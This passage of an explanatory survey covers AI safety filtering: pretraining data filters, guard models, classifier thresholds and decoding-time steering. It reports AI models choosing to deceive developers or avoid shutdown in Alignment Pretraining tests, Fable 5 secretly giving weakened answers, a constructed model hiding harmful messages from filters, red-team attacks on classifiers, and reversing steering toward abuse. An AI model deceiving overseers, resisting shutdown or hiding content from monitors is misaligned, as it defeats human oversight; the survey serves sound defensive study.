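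The attack success rate measures how often a model goes along with harmful requests, not how often it writes abuse unprompted. Filtering can reduce unprompted abuse without lowering the attack success rate.

### Filtering out hazardous knowledge

Filtering proved a better safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* than in these studies, though for a different purpose. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that it worked very well at keeping models from learning facts that could help someone make a biological weapon. For safety, they tested this with a public set of questions that are related to the subject but harmless in themselves.

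The main filter had two stages. A blocklist flagged documents containing several suspicious terms, and a classifier then selected which of those to remove. The blocklist flagged fewer than 10% of documents, so the classifier used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. The researchers also tried a stricter version that removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining documents. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens.

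On the original multiple-choice test of the models' knowledge, always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, while random guessing would score 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version, but their general knowledge seemed unaffected.

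The filtered models also resisted learning the hazardous subjects later, even when the researchers fine-tuned them on 300 million tokens of text about those subjects over 10,000 steps. Safeguards added in post-training failed after less than a tenth as much fine-tuning. One of these safeguards quickly stopped working even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text.

This protection has limits. The filtered models could answer correctly when the researchers put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, so a model with access to a search engine could look up what it hadn't learned in training. O'Brien and colleagues also admit that 300 million tokens is not very much for a determined attacker, although good training text on such subjects may be expensive to produce.

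How much fine-tuning it takes to undo a filter also depends on what one measures. *DETER* (2026) filtered medical text out of the pretraining data for models with about a billion parameters. After fine-tuning on 100,000 tokens from medical papers, a filtered model could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered one. A method that also trained the model *against* medical text during pretraining raised this to 2.09 million tokens, which is still very little. Predicting medical prose may be easier to relearn than the facts needed to answer hard questions, which could explain part of the difference from *Deep Ignorance*.

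Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that filters can be much more precise than this. They removed individual medical words and phrases instead of whole documents. An unfiltered model needed only about 1/7,000 of the computing power to predict medical text as well as their largest filtered model, which had 1.8 billion parameters. When the filter removed whole documents, the unfiltered model needed about 1/30. Both kinds of filter became more effective as the models grew, at least up to this size.

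### Knowledge and propensity

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for biology but not for toxicity because biology is a matter of knowledge and toxicity is a propensity, meaning something a model tends to do. Facts about a virus are precise and appear in only a few documents, so a filter can remove them. Abuse and obedience to harmful requests don't depend on precise facts. A model can form an insult from ordinary words, and it may need examples of abuse in its training data to learn to avoid it.

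Some of the evidence from Rathi and Radford supports this. They taught their models to refuse medical questions while still answering others. The model that had never seen medical words learned this better than the unfiltered one, refusing about twice as many medical questions. Rathi and Radford explain that it only had to tell unfamiliar words from familiar ones. Toxicity is harder, because a model will have seen most of the words in an insult in harmless text. The result also depended on the filtering method, since the model trained without whole medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

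In *No Safe Dose* (2026), image generators trained without any images that a safety classifier had flagged still produced unsafe pictures, apparently by combining elements that were each harmless. Making the filter stricter did not solve the problem. Language models may do something similar with words, although results for images do not necessarily carry over to text.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models behave badly partly because they are trained on so many stories about AI behaving badly. Each test question described a situation in which an AI could, for example, deceive its developers or avoid being shut down, and the model had to choose between a good and a bad action. A model with 6.9 billion parameters, trained on ordinary web text, chose the bad action 45% of the time. Removing most text about AI from the training data lowered this to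 31%, and lowered the rate on a second set of questions from 40% to 22%.

Filtering can therefore weaken a propensity. Longpre and colleagues had already found that filtering made models write less toxic text. But Tice and colleagues got a much larger effect by adding invented stories about AI behaving well to unfiltered web text. The stories made up about 1% of the training data, and the share of bad choices fell from 45% to 9%. The difference between this model and the one trained without the stories persisted after both had the same post-training.

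The hypothesis therefore needs to be weaker. Filtering can reduce a bad tendency but usually leaves some of it, and good examples may reduce it more. Even this version relies on comparisons between very different experiments. The studies that found problems with filtering out toxicity used models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, while *Deep Ignorance* used larger ones and a different kind of attack. O'Brien and colleagues did test several of the SafeLM researchers' models, and found that filtering did not consistently make them harder to corrupt by fine-tuning. A better test would filter the same training data once for toxicity and once for a body of facts, train a model on each version, and attack both models in the same way.

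### Where falsehoods fall

If a filter removed every page claiming that coughing can stop a heart attack, a model would be less likely to repeat that myth. These pages are hard to isolate because pages that spread a myth and pages that debunk it use many of the same words. A classifier can recognise virology by its vocabulary, but to keep only the pages that debunk a myth, it would have to distinguish true claims from false ones. A model trained without any mention of the myth might also be less able to correct a user who believed it.

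There may be less false text to remove than one would expect. False text that otherwise looks just like high-quality text would be especially harmful to train on, but *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that Common Crawl does not contain large amounts of it.

Filtering can worsen the problem of invented answers, because models produce them when they lack knowledge. When Rathi and Radford asked their filtered models common health questions, some answers were nonsense, but others were fluent and false. One model wrote that dry lips can be a symptom of cancer or heart disease. Removing facts from the training data does not teach a model to answer "I don't know", so Rathi and Radford had to train their models separately to refuse.

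Writing deliberate misinformation seems to depend more on a model's propensity and general writing skill than on its knowledge of the subject. To argue for a false claim, a model needs to write clearly and know what readers find convincing, and it learns both from harmless text. It may not need to know anything about the subject, because the user can supply the story, as Chen and Shu did with ChatGPT. Even the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could use facts from the prompt that they had never learned. Filtering might still keep a model from learning technical details that would make a lie more convincing to experts.

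O'Brien and colleagues also had Claude write false versions of biology papers and mixed these into the training data, hoping that the model would learn wrong facts in place of dangerous ones. This didn't work much better than filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false papers often improved the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the papers taught the models to recognise likely answers to test questions. They also think the papers contradicted one another too much to produce a consistent false belief. An earlier experiment at Anthropic did change what a model believed, so carefully designed false training text can work.

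Filtering seems least useful against falsehoods that people ask for, though this is partly a guess from related cases. The refusals in SafeLM's training data covered disinformation, but its main results combine all kinds of harmful requests, so they don't show how well the method worked for disinformation alone.

### What developers disclose

It is hard to tell how much filtering companies do. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mentioned filtering harmful text in 2025, but none gave precise details of what or how much they had removed, or how they had checked the results.

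Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a more recent model, trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, whose weights anyone can download. The company filtered out sexual content and personal data, but left filters for other individual harms to future work. It relied on later training for much of the model's safety, and reports that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests. The research on fine-tuning gives some reason to doubt that this behaviour would last if someone retrained the model.

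Developers could disclose more about their data and filters without publishing the harmful text. Maini and colleagues propose a standard report card for each dataset, showing how its pages score for harm and how often different kinds of harmful language appear. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) is an audit that found filters removing text about marginalised groups. It recommends that developers publish their word lists and the share of text each filter flags.

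Companies also have a commercial reason to filter less. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* reports that a developer with plenty of computing power but limited text may get the best model by using no quality filter. The study concerns general ability, not safety, but it means that each page a safety filter removes could become a greater loss to the model.

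## Filtering what the model has written

Developers can also give a trained model a filter, a separate program that checks the user's prompt, the model's reply or both, and decides whether to show the user the reply. This leaves the model's knowledge intact, and a company can change the filter without retraining the model. But the filter has to check every exchange, even though nearly all of them are harmless.

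### Classifiers, guard models and written policies

The traditional filter is a classifier with fixed categories, such as hate or self-harm. As OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains, people label thousands of examples according to a written policy, and the classifier learns to predict the labels without being given the policy. The classifier is fast and needs little compute to run, but it has to be retrained when the policy changes.

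A guard model is a language model trained to detect harmful prompts and replies. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes one that the Chinese company Alibaba trained on 1.19 million examples. It sorts harmful replies into eight categories, including violence, sexual content and copyright violation.

Developers usually report a guard's accuracy as an F1 score. This combines recall, the share of harmful texts that the guard catches, with precision, the share of its flags that are right:

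F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The largest Qwen3Guard averaged 83.9 out of 100 on seven sets of English replies, compared with 79.9 for WildGuard and 70.7 for Meta's Llama Guard 3. The comparison slightly favors Qwen3Guard, because its developers used the better of two settings on each test. Guards can fail badly outside English. On one multilingual set of prompts, WildGuard scored 93.9 in English and 17.3 in Arabic.

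The third kind of filter is given a written policy along with the text to check. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard reasons about how the policy applies to the text, then gives a verdict. A gaming forum could write a rule against discussing cheats and start using it the same day. In one test, OpenAI supplied several policies at once and counted a verdict as correct only if it was right under all of them. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*, the larger version was correct 46.3% of the time, and GPT-5 43.2%. OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate, and that reasoning about every text is slow and expensive.

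### Checking a reply as it appears

Chat services usually show a reply while the model is still writing it. A guard that needs the complete text must either delay the reply or check it after the user has read it. Rereading the text at intervals is wasteful, because a guard that starts again from the beginning every 32 tokens processes 1,760 tokens to check a 320-token reply.

A streaming guard avoids this by updating its verdict with each new token. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) uses a small language model as the guard and applies a simple classifier to its internal state after each token, instead of having it generate text. That state depends only on the text so far, so a single pass over the reply gives a verdict at every token.

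To train such a guard, developers need to know where each harmful reply becomes harmful. The Qwen team cut replies off after each token and had several models continue them. If at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial, a large model judged whether the text up to that token was already unsafe. The team marked the first token that met both conditions as the start of the harm. The second condition is needed because a harmless opening can have mostly harmful continuations.

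The streaming version of Qwen3Guard scored about two points lower on average than the version that reads whole replies. In a test with 813 replies, its first flag fell in the human annotators' chosen sentence in about 86% of cases.

Checking a reply many times also creates more chances for a false alarm. *SentGuard* (2026), which checks replies sentence by sentence, therefore measures how often a guard flags a safe reply at any point. If each check independently had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, a safe reply of 20 sentences would have about a 2% chance of being stopped. Qwen3Guard reduces the problem by waiting until two tokens in a row look harmful before flagging a reply.

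### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a model writes 1,000,000 replies, of which 1,000 are harmful. A filter catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It stops 950 harmful replies and 9,990 harmless ones, so only 8.7% of the replies it flags are harmful. On a test set in which half the texts were harmful, about 99% of the texts the same filter flagged would be harmful.

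Real traffic shows a similar effect. *Baszta* (2026), a paper on a Polish safety classifier, cites results for three guards on messages from real users, only a few percent of which were harmful. The best guard's flags were right 77.7% of the time, another guard's 31.6%, and the smallest Qwen3Guard's 11.4%. Some of Qwen3Guard's "wrong" flags may have been right under its own, broader policy. Even so, a high score on a test set full of harmful text is a poor guide to how many harmless users a filter will interrupt. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial filter, therefore also estimates precision for traffic that is 1%, 5% and 10% harmful.

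When harm is rare, a filter's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, depends mostly on how often it flags harmless cases. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) considers a defence that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless cases. If one case in 1,000 is an attack, 47.4% of the defence's flags are correct.

The rate of false flags also depends on how risky the harmless text looks. In *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), two text guards blocked harmful requests more often than ordinary harmless ones, by 87 and 80 percentage points. These gaps fell to 22 and 71 points when the harmless requests looked risky. In the developer's own tests in *Exstill* (2026), a new guard flagged 9.8% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful, while gpt-oss-safeguard and two versions of Qwen3Guard flagged between 17.8% and 29.2%. People who ask about medicine, crime or computer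 security for good reasons are therefore likely to be wrongly refused more often than the average user.

### Choosing a threshold

Most filters produce a score, and the developer chooses the score at which the filter acts. The next table shows three thresholds for the filter in the example, assuming that the scores of harmful and harmless replies follow two bell curves of equal width.

| Threshold | Harmful replies stopped | Harmful replies missed | Harmless replies stopped | Flags that are right |
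|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 990 | 10 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| Middle | 950 | 50 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| High | 811 | 189 | 999 | 44.8% |

Moving from the middle threshold to the low one stops 40 more harmful replies and 39,960 more harmless ones. That is worthwhile only if missing a harmful reply is at least 999 times as bad as stopping a harmless one. That ratio seems excessive for insults but may not be for help with a biological weapon.

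When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it chose to accept more false alarms in order to reduce misses. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this a safety margin. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. Harmful and harmless biology can look alike. Making a live vaccine, for instance, requires growing the pathogen it protects against.

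In August, Anthropic reduced the number of biology-related interventions by about 85% by rewriting the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, then retraining it. A better classifier can both miss fewer dangerous requests and flag fewer harmless ones, whereas moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. Anthropic says the new version still generally catches dangerous requests, but does not give a miss rate.

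The best threshold also depends on whose policy the filter enforces. Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "controversial", which users can treat as unsafe (the strict setting) or safe (the loose setting). On Aegis, a strictly labelled set of prompts, the largest version scored 91.4 with the strict setting and 76.0 with the loose one. On a more permissively labelled set from OpenAI, it scored 68.8 with the strict setting and 81.3 with the loose one.

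### Using a cheap filter first

Using two filters in sequence can reduce errors as well as cost. In the example, the first filter flags 10,940 replies. If an equally accurate second filter checked only these, and its errors were independent of the first one's, it would stop about 900 harmful replies and 100 harmless ones, so about 90% of its flags would be right. Real filters tend to make some of the same mistakes, so the improvement is usually smaller.

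Anthropic has published results for a filtering system that blocks help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared an older design with three newer ones. The researchers paid people to try to get dangerous answers past each system, and counted it as a serious failure of the system if an attempt got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

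| System | Relative computing cost | Serious failures per 1,000 attempts | Refusals in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| A small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| A probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

Checking the prompt and reply together helps because some replies are hard to judge on their own. "Double the amount and leave it overnight" could be advice about bread dough or about something dangerous.

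The probe in the last system reads activations that the model has already computed. For one open Google model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate guard model with four billion parameters needs about 8 billion. The probe checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to the larger classifier, and the final score combines the probe's and the classifier's results. They also found that the errors of a probe and a classifier are more independent of each other than the errors of two classifiers.

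The cost reduction is large and clear. The improvement in security over the two systems above it is less certain, because the last row rests on a single serious failure in about 198,000 attempts. The 0.05% refusal rate in ordinary use includes any justified refusals, so the false refusal rate may be lower. These results also cover a narrow subject, so they do not show that a filter for abuse or misinformation would be equally accurate.

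OpenAI also uses small classifiers to pick out sensitive subjects such as biology and self-harm, and then has a reasoning model review that content. In some recent launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of the total computing power. *PGuard* (2026) describes a similar arrangement that can score only some of the tokens to save more computation.

### What happens after a flag

The harm from wrongly flagging a reply depends on what the service does next. It can block the reply and show a standard refusal, or send it to a human moderator. It can also have a model rewrite the reply, which may keep the useful parts, though the filter then has to check the new version. If the reply is being streamed, the software can delete the last few tokens and change something before the model continues.

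Another option is to draw a new reply. This works well when harmful replies are rare accidents, but less well when a prompt often produces them. Suppose half of all replies to a prompt are harmful, and the filter has the same error rates as before. If the service blocks every flagged reply, 2.5% of users who send the prompt receive a harmful one. If it keeps drawing until a reply passes, 4.8% do, because everyone eventually gets an answer. (Best-of-k selection is a related method that draws several replies and keeps the one with the highest score.)

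Fable 5 passes flagged requests to a less capable Claude model, so a user whose harmless question triggers the filter usually still gets an answer. At launch, Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Its developer guide distinguishes a block by a classifier from a refusal by the model itself, and the software reports which classifier blocked the request.

Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's Fable 5 at first gave deliberately weakened answers to some requests about developing advanced AI, without telling the user. After researchers protested, the company began visibly switching these requests to a different model instead. In a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, the company said that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because users can probe them, while hidden ones can be narrower and cause few false alarms. It said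 that hiding the safeguard had been the wrong trade-off. Users who don't know that an answer has been weakened may believe it, whereas after a refusal they can rephrase the question or look elsewhere.

### The four test cases

The four examples from the first section would be difficult for such filters in different ways. A classifier that reacts mainly to words would probably flag the slur in the news report. A guard that reads the whole report could recognise the quotation, though not reliably, as Gligorić and colleagues found with GPT-4. A filter that sees only the villain's speech would probably flag it too. If the filter also sees the request for a chapter of a novel, that context is a reason to allow the speech, but it doesn't show whether the user will later post the speech as a manifesto.

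None of Qwen3Guard's categories clearly covers the polite claim that coughing can stop a heart attack. A company could write a policy against false medical claims, but the filter would then need to identify this one as false, either from its training or by checking a reliable source. A small guard model may encode less medical knowledge than the model it supervises.

A filter would have to detect that the original risk was missing to catch the warning about the contraceptive pill. A policy could require every statement about increased risk to include the original risk, but no policy can list every fact whose omission might mislead someone.

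A filter can usually recognise an insult from its words alone, but not a quotation or a falsehood. Political claims also raise the problem of who decides what is true. Qwen3Guard has a category for harmful false information about governments, history and public figures. On a Chinese test of politically sensitive replies, its largest version scored 90.4, while none of seven other guards scored above 46.5. Qwen3Guard's developers wrote both the policy and the test, so the gap may partly reflect differences between their policy and those of the other guards.

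### Harm that an outside filter cannot detect

Some harmful replies may be impossible for any practical filter to recognise. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove this for a specially constructed model, using a cryptographic device called a time-lock puzzle. Such a puzzle is quick to create but slow to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. The classic version asks for

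r^(2^t) mod n

where n is the product of two large primes. Someone who knows the primes can take a shortcut. As far as cryptographers know, anyone else has to square r, square the result, and so on t times in a row.

Ball and colleagues construct a model whose word choices look random but encode a puzzle with a harmful message inside. An efficient filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it cannot distinguish the model's text from a harmless model's, even if it runs for longer than the model did. The text is harmful by the researchers' own measure, which does solve the puzzle and rates the text by the hidden message.

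The measure of harm represents what eventually happens in the world, which neither the model nor the filter has access to in advance. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. They also prove a similar result for prompt filters, but only for those that run much faster than the model.

These theorems assume that time-lock puzzles exist, which is widely believed but unproven. They also show only that filters fail for some models, and nobody has shown that an ordinary model hides messages in its choice of words. Ball and colleagues reply that an outside filter, such as a regulator's, should work with any model. They add that weaknesses that once seemed contrived have led to real attacks, including the 2016 theft of more than $60 million worth of the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

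Ball and colleagues accept that an output filter is easy to build where harm is easy to judge. So the theorem does not rule out filters for plain insults or for false claims that anyone can check. It is more relevant to advice whose consequences appear much later.

It also does not rule out looking inside the model. In a later version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) argue that auditors should have access to a model's weights, and that developers cannot make prompts safe with filters that use far less computing power than the model. Anthropic's probe already reads the model's activations, but the theorems do not show that such access is enough.

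Dutt (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, tested several current models with prompts designed to produce harmful replies. Giving the filters more computing power reduced the rate of harmful output, but the rate always levelled off above zero. Ordinary classification errors could produce the same pattern, so the experiment does not show that the barrier in the proofs limits filters in practice.

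## Steering the choice of words during generation

Decoding-time control acts earlier than an output filter. Before the model chooses each token, software raises the probability of some candidates and lowers that of others. The model's weights stay the same, so a developer can add, adjust or remove the control without retraining. The property the developer wants the text to have is called the attribute. It can be "not toxic", but researchers have also used these methods to control topic, mood, formality and rhyme.

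### The rule behind the methods

Let x be a complete text and a the attribute. The model supplies P(x), the probability that it writes x. The developer wants P(x | a), the probability of x among only those texts that have the attribute. Bayes' theorem connects the two:

P(x | a) = P(x) × P(a | x) ÷ P(a)

P(a) is the share of all the model's texts that have the attribute. It is the same for every x, so it only rescales the result:

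P(x | a) ∝ P(x) × P(a | x)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". To get non-toxic text, one multiplies the original probability of each text by the probability that it is non-toxic, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Two texts that are equally likely to be non-toxic keep their relative probabilities. Ideal control would therefore change only the controlled attribute of the model's writing, in this case toxicity.

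Many methods add an exponent ω (omega) for the strength of control:

P(x) × P(a | x)^ω

Setting ω to 0 gives the original model, and setting it to 1 gives exactly Bayes' theorem. If two texts are equally probable under the original model and their chances of being harmless are 0.9 and 0.6, the safer text becomes 1.5 times as likely as the other at ω = 1 and about 58 times as likely at ω = 10. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, leave out the exponent ω because any value other than 1 departs from the theorem.

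A simple way to follow the rule exactly is to draw complete texts and discard those that lack the attribute. A service that redraws flagged replies does this, except when its filter makes mistakes. If 97% of texts are harmless, this method takes barely more than one draw on average. If only one text in a thousand has the attribute, it takes an average of a thousand draws, which is why Yang and Klein call it inefficient.

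Steering one token at a time avoids this waste. The same theorem gives

P(next token | text so far, a) ∝ P(next token | text so far) × P(a | text so far and next token)

The model already computes the probability of the next token. The other factor, the attribute probability, is the chance that the *finished* text will have the attribute, given how it begins. The methods differ mainly in how they estimate the attribute probability.

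### Control codes, gradients and paired models

Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) avoided the estimate in *CTRL* by training a model to produce P(x | a) directly. They began each training text with a code showing its source, such as Wikipedia, Horror or Reviews. Given the opening "A knife", the model wrote about a scream and a spider under the Horror code, and wrote a satisfied customer's review under the Reviews code. The tags that Maini and colleagues inserted in harmful text are a related idea. However, the developer has to choose the codes before training, and training this model of 1.63 billion parameters took about two weeks on 256 processor cores. The codes are also of limited use for excluding a kind of text, because they work by requesting one.

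*Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) introduced PPLM, a method that adds a tiny classifier to an existing model. Before each token, the classifier uses the model's activations to estimate the probability that the text has the desired attribute. PPLM then calculates which small change to the stored activations would raise that estimate, makes the change, and repeats this three to ten times before computing new token probabilities. It also penalises changes that move these probabilities far from the original ones, because otherwise the text soon becomes unrealistic. Welbl and colleagues later combined PPLM with filters.

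In tests on a version of GPT-2 with 345 million parameters, PPLM reduced the share of toxic texts from 63.6% to 4.6% when the prompts were strings of tokens designed to provoke racist output. When short prompts only named an ethnic or religious group, the share fell from 10% to 6% for one group and from 12% to 4% for another, but rose from 8% to 10% for a third.

PPLM is also very slow. In tests by Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, it needed 3.1 seconds per token, compared with 0.06 seconds for the model on its own. Their alternative, GeDi, needed 0.095 seconds. It uses a small language model with two codes, one for the wanted attribute and one for its opposite. The software looks up how probable the text is under each code and applies Bayes' theorem again. If both kinds of text are equally common, then

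P(a | x) = P(x | a) ÷ (P(x | a) + P(x | not a))

This method is fast because a language model computes the probabilities of all possible next tokens at once. It needs only two passes through the small model, while an ordinary classifier would have to process tens of thousands of candidates separately. Comparing the probabilities under the two codes also cancels out whatever the two kinds of text have in common. For example, a guide model trained on film reviews makes the word "cinematic" more likely under both the positive and the negative code, so the word gains little from the comparison and the steered text need not turn into a film review.

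### Experts and anti-experts

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, simplified this further. They trained one language model on harmless comments (the expert) and another on toxic comments (the anti-expert), and used the ratio of their probabilities to adjust the base model:

new probability ∝ base × (expert ÷ anti-expert)^α

Here α (alpha) sets the strength. This rule is close to GeDi's, which uses the probability that the text is harmless. By Bayes' theorem, the ratio here is proportional to the *odds* that the text is harmless, which is that probability divided by the probability that the text is toxic.

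Suppose a text begins "Our new neighbours are" and only three tokens can follow. With α at 1, the calculation is:

| Token | Base | Expert | Anti-expert | Expert ÷ anti-expert | Base × ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| friendly | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 2.00 | 1.000 | 0.64 |
| loud | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 1.80 | 0.540 | 0.35 |
| idiots | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.016 | 0.01 |

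The insult "idiots" drops from one time in five to about one in a hundred, while "loud", a complaint but not an insult, becomes slightly more likely. With α at 2, the value Liu and colleagues used against toxicity, "idiots" falls to about one in 2,300. On the same numbers, GeDi's rule with an exponent of 1 would leave the probability of "idiots" at 0.03, but its recommended exponent is 30.

Before combining the models, the software removes every token whose probability under the base model is too low. This matters because the ratio can be large for a token that makes no sense in context if the anti-expert gives it an even lower probability than the expert does.

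In the main experiment, Liu and colleagues steered GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters). They trained the anti-expert on about 160,000 comments that at least half of the human annotators had labeled toxic, and the expert on 1.4 million that no annotator had. On 10,000 harmless prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, with 25 attempts at each, the toxicity probability fell from 52.0% to 12.8%. With GeDi, it was 21.7%. PPLM hardly helped. Its toxicity probability was 51.8% on a tenth of the prompts, although the earlier result for GPT-2 with PPLM was 17%. PPLM may be very sensitive to its settings, which Liu and colleagues chose using only twenty prompts.

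When the non-toxic expert from DExperts wrote text by itself, the toxicity probability was still 46.4%. It was 19.1% when the researchers kept the anti-expert but replaced the expert with the base model. A model of what to avoid therefore reduced toxicity much more than a model of good text, though the two together worked best. This fits the evidence from pretraining that examples of abuse can help reduce it.

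People confirmed the direction of the result. In comparisons on 120 prompts, they judged the steered text less toxic than GPT-2's ten percentage points more often than the reverse, and equally fluent. (A later section compares what the methods cost in fluency and variety.)

DExperts also needs little compute, training data or access to the model it steers. Experts with 124 million parameters steered GPT-2 Large as effectively as experts of its own size did. With about 650 toxic comments and three minutes of training, the method was roughly as effective as GeDi. Liu and colleagues also steered GPT-3 Ada, which they could use only through OpenAI's online service. The service provided the probabilities of the top 100 tokens, and DExperts used these to lower Ada's toxicity probability from 51.5% to 11.1%.

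Liu and colleagues acknowledge that anyone can reverse the method by making α negative, which steers the model towards abuse. In a test of rewriting sentences to change their tone, a negative α also turned "Oatmilk is tasty and good for the environment" into a claim that it is toxic and bad for the environment. Changing the tone changed a factual claim because nothing in the formula rewards truth. Steering against falsehood would require an attribute probability that measures whether the text is true, which a model can't learn from the tone of comments.

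### When only the whole sentence is harmful

A sentence can be abusive even if each of its words is harmless. Suppose a text begins "People from that town should never be", and the model continues with "allowed" 70% of the time and "underestimated" 30%. Neither word is toxic, but 60% of the sentences that continue with "allowed" become abusive (for example, "allowed near children"), compared with 2% of those that continue with "underestimated".

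Bayes' theorem gives 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.28 for "allowed" and 0.30 × 0.98 = 0.294 for "underestimated", which rescale to 0.49 and 0.51. Software that judges only the text so far would leave the probabilities at 0.70 and 0.30. It would then have to intervene later, when the abuse is only a word or two away and there may be few natural ways to finish the sentence.

Yang and Klein distinguish this problem from constraints that software can easily enforce at each step, such as never using a particular word. Whether a text is abusive or on topic depends on how it ends, so calculating the exact probability of either partway through would require considering every possible continuation, weighted by its probability. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 continuations of 20 tokens.

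GeDi and DExperts take some account of what comes next, because their guide models were trained on complete comments. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a woman rejects a man's advance, and the text continues with "he grabbed". The toxic model then gives "her" more weight than "his", although both words are harmless on their own. But such guides reflect how sentences end in their training comments, and the steered model might end them differently.

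**Best-of-k selection** waits until the sentence is finished. The model writes k complete replies, a classifier or reward model scores each one, and the software keeps the reply with the highest score. If each reply independently has a chance p of being acceptable, the chance that at least one of them is acceptable is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each reply has a 90% chance of being acceptable, four replies almost guarantee an acceptable one, but if the chance is 5%, even ten replies give only a 40% chance. Generating k replies also means writing k times as much text, and the user can't see any of it until the software has chosen a reply. The reward model's mistakes matter more as k grows, because a larger set is more likely to contain a bad reply that the reward model overrates. The score can also measure something other than safety, so the same procedure can select the most persuasive reply, as later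 sections discuss.

Dathathri and colleagues tested this kind of selection on its own and together with PPLM. Human raters judged whether the texts had the intended mood or topic:

| Method | Intended mood | Intended topic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, one text | 19.3% | 11.1% |
| GPT-2, best of several | 41.5% | 15.8% |
| PPLM, one text | 39.6% | 46.9% |
| PPLM, best of several | 73.7% | 51.7% |

Selection doubled the success rate for mood but did little for topic. Dathathri and colleagues explain that GPT-2 often writes, for example, a negative sentence by chance, so there are suitable texts to select. The topic score, which was a crude one based on word lists, may also have picked the wrong text often. With a perfect judge, choosing from two independent texts would have raised the success rate for topic from 11.1% to 21%, if every prompt had the same chance of success. Steering and selection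 worked best together, because steering makes suitable texts more common and selection then finds them.

**Lookahead** estimates how the text will end before the model has written it. Yang and Klein's method, FUDGE, trains a classifier on unfinished texts. They cut a labeled text off after each token and give every fragment the complete text's label, so the classifier learns to predict that label from the beginning of a text. At each step of generation, it checks the model's 200 most likely next tokens.

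Yang and Klein's clearest test of FUDGE was poetry. Given the first line of a rhyming couplet by Shakespeare, GPT-2 had to write a second line with the right metre, the right rhyme and a complete ending. It never succeeded on its own or with PPLM. A version fine-tuned for the task succeeded 21% of the time, and GPT-2 with FUDGE succeeded 44% of the time. Shakespeare's own lines passed the automatic check only 45% of the time, so the test was rather narrow. In one case, the tenth syllable had to rhyme with "fear". After seven syllables, FUDGE led the model to write "pretty" instead of going straight to "clear", so that "clear" fell on the tenth. Yang and Klein did not test FUDGE on toxicity.

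*Reward-Augmented Decoding* (2023) introduced RAD, which replaces the yes-or-no classifier with a small reward model trained to predict a text's final score from any point in it. RAD multiplies the probability of each candidate token by e^(β × reward), where β (beta) sets the strength of the steering. At β = 50, a token whose predicted reward is 0.1 higher than another's gets a multiplier about 150 times as large. The reward model works from left to right and stores its earlier calculations, so it processes only the newest token at each step.

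### Calculating the future instead of guessing it

FUDGE and RAD need a new classifier or reward model for each attribute. In *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations*, Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues (2026) instead train a simple model to imitate the language model. Software can exactly add up the simple model's probabilities for all possible continuations.

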